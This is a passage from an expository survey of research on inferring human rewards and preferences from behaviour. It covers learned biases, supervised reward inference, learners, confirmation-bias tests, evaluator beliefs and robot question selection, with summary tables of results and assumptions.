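*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to people who attend to only part of a task. The method calculates how probable a person's actions would be under each simplified version of the task she might have in mind, then chooses the attention biases that make the actions most probable overall. Only the biases are unknown in this calculation, and recovering them requires an accurate model of everything else.

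### Learning biases from simulated people

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead. Their simulated people moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Each kind also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all.

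In one method, the network learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. A second method, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour. The table shows how much of the attainable reward someone would get by planning perfectly with the inferred reward.

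| Method | Average over all twelve | Perfect planner | Noisy planner without other biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network assumes noisy planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network learns both, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network learns both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
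| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning from known rewards gave the best average. The 2.6% score shows how much the second method depends on assuming that people are roughly rational. Without that starting point, nothing in the method favours the true reward over its negative.

Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because a neural network only approximates planning. For a perfect planner, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact calculation also scored at least 96% for four of the five biases without noise, even though it ignored the biases. It failed badly when some choices were noisy, so neither approach was reliable in every case. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what we already know about human biases. They also call it a strong assumption that people have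 the same biases across many tasks, because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

*Supervised Reward Inference* uses no planner. It trains a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the grids, the method came close to the maximum score for all twelve kinds of simulated person.

Inferring the reward also worked when the behaviour didn't achieve the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the demonstrator only reached towards the destination. The score was 1 for bringing the object to the destination and 0 for getting it no closer. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

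These results required a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. In a version with misleading demonstrations, the score on the same kind of task was 0.78 with all these data, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each. Where the labels didn't cover every state that a policy might reach, the inferred reward sometimes had loopholes.

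The method guarantees that, as the training data grow, the inferred reward approaches the average reward of everyone who behaves in the observed way, and that the best policy for this reward does as well on average as the behaviour allows. The guarantee requires a sufficiently flexible network, successful training, and new people whose behaviour and rewards come from the same distribution as the training data.

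Nora exercises on 69% of evenings in the noisy example, and so does someone who simply enjoys exercise. The method would give both the same average reward, weighted by how common each kind of person was in the training data. These frequencies replace description lengths as the prior. But the training data must include people's true rewards. A simulator or a game with stated rules can supply these, but nobody has a list of them for ordinary life.

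### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. A person new to films may try several genres before she settles on thrillers, and an observer who took her early choices at face value would misjudge her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what we can learn from someone who is still learning.

They first assume only that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An assistant can then do nearly as well as she does by repeating her last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total loss stays within some limit, the assistant loses at most 1 point more than that limit. For example, if she loses at most 30 points over a thousand evenings, the assistant loses at most 31.

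Suppose she watches a thriller every evening. The assistant can infer that she likes no other films more, but it learns nothing else about her preferences. She may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total error of any method for estimating her whole reward grows in proportion to the number of evenings.

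A better result is possible for a person whose choices stay noisy while her estimates of her own rewards improve. If the observer knows how noisy her choices are, he can infer how much she values each option, up to a constant, from how often she chooses it. When the total error in her estimates grows as the square root of the number of evenings, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so with a hundred times as many evenings, the average error per evening falls to about a tenth. The bound on the observer's error is much weaker if she rarely chooses one of the options. When her choices affect later situations, the method estimates long-run values rather than rewards, so it does not rule out potential shaping.

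Both results assume that she is heading towards what she wants, so they would not help with the weak-will account of Nora, who keeps losing by making the same mistake every evening.

### Biases that do not fade

A person can also learn from a distorted view of what happens to her. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated person who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, and she notices every success but also mistakes a third of the failures for successes. The option will seem to her to succeed 60% of the time. If she misreads every option's results in this way, she will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options really have the higher success rates.

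An observer who sees only her choices, and doesn't know the true rates, therefore learns nothing about whether she is biased. In simulations, standard classifiers were right 50% of the time, even after 800 choices. An observer who could also see the outcomes did learn whether she was biased.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose, because it gets stronger as a person becomes more confident. Biechy and colleagues propose making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person will soon stop choosing it, while a person with a strong confirmation bias will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. In their simulations, the two became at least 90% distinguishable after 16 rounds if the observer controlled which option the person took, and after 27 if the person chose freely. Their theorem guaranteed a result within 260 rounds.

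The test works for only some forms of bias, and can reveal nothing about someone who always recognises failures but misses some successes at a constant rate. Someone who keeps choosing the option may also have good reasons to believe in it. Biechy and colleagues haven't tried the test on people, and they point out that 16 failures in a row would frustrate anyone. They also say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify.

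### What evaluators believe

Many systems learn from people's ratings of behaviour rather than from the people's own actions. In one early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for being in front of a ball because they thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests interpreting each rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. A high rating would then be evidence that she values grasping.

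They assume that she gives each feature of an outcome a weight, and that her rating is the sum of the weights of the features she believes are present. If the observer knows her beliefs, the remaining ambiguity is the set of weight changes that leave all her ratings the same but alter the true value of some outcome.

For example, suppose a person rates a cleaning robot from photographs, and she values cleanliness at 3 points and tidiness at 1. If she believes that every tidy room is clean and every untidy room is dirty, she will give ratings of 4 and 0. Any two weights that add up to 4 would fit those ratings. If she then sees a photograph of a room that she believes is clean but untidy, she will give it 3, and the observer can work out both weights whether or not she is right about the room.

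Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every feature combination that can really occur is a weighted sum, with negative weights allowed, of the combinations she believes she has seen. The observer must know what she believes. If she had noticed that the hand missed the ball and was rewarding a good attempt, the observer would draw the wrong conclusion. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that a more flexible model of her beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent the same values and ratings and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such models from large pretrained AI models, but their work is theoretical and they don't measure any gain.

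### Choosing what to ask

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks people to choose between two movements. Someone showing it how to carry a mug of coffee might keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to other people. In its prior, the robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about distance from people, and treats features such as a nearby apple as probably irrelevant. It then asks about pairs of movements that differ mainly in how close the mug gets to people.

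In simulations, this prior produced 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people. Both the prior and a short explanation of the robot's uncertainty led to significantly better results. But the experimenters gave the participants their objectives, and the robot had information on which features were neglected. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a known goal efficiently, which is easier than finding out what they value.

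The method assumes that a person who treats a feature inconsistently wasn't paying attention to it, but she might not care about it. Her answers could correct that mistake if they reflect her values. If the robot wrongly decides that she neglected a feature she had taught well, it throws away good information and has to ask more questions to replace it. When it asks her to focus on one feature, her answers don't show how to balance that feature against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but results got worse as the questions continued.

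### Matching evidence to ambiguity

Questions and ratings usually concern choices or outcomes, so they don't automatically remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. To remove it, the observer can use another environment or assume part of the reward. Rawat and Rust note that instead of knowing the reward of one action, the observer can know a policy whose average reward is zero in every state. An assumption about such a policy can be wrong in the same way as a bad anchor. If the observer assumed that tossing a coin each evening gave Nora zero on average whether or not she was fit, the inferred reward would again give fitness no value.

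| What is uncertain | Evidence that helps | What the observer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several accounts with different predictions is right | Observations or questions where the predictions differ | One of the accounts is close to the truth |
| Which reward lies behind a policy when the planner is known | Behaviour in suitably different environments, or a known reward in every state | The reward stays the same, or the known part is correct |
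| How strong a familiar bias is | Tasks with known goals, or choices made in advance | The bias works the same way elsewhere |
| What someone who is still learning likes best | Her later choices | Her mistakes fade with experience |
| Whether someone misperceives outcomes | A record of the outcomes, or tests that change them | The misperception has a form that the test can detect |
| What an evaluator's rating refers to | A model of what she believes happened | The model is accurate or flexible enough |
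| Whether the reward is zero, or just a copy of the behaviour | Tasks with known goals, statements, or a requirement that goals compress behaviour | The planner carries over, people mean what they say, or real goals are compressive |
| Whether the reward or its opposite is right | Tasks with known goals | The planner carries over, or people do better than chance |
| Whether a habit is a value or a mistake | Labelled examples, statements, or differences between actions and approval | Someone has judged correctly which evidence to trust |
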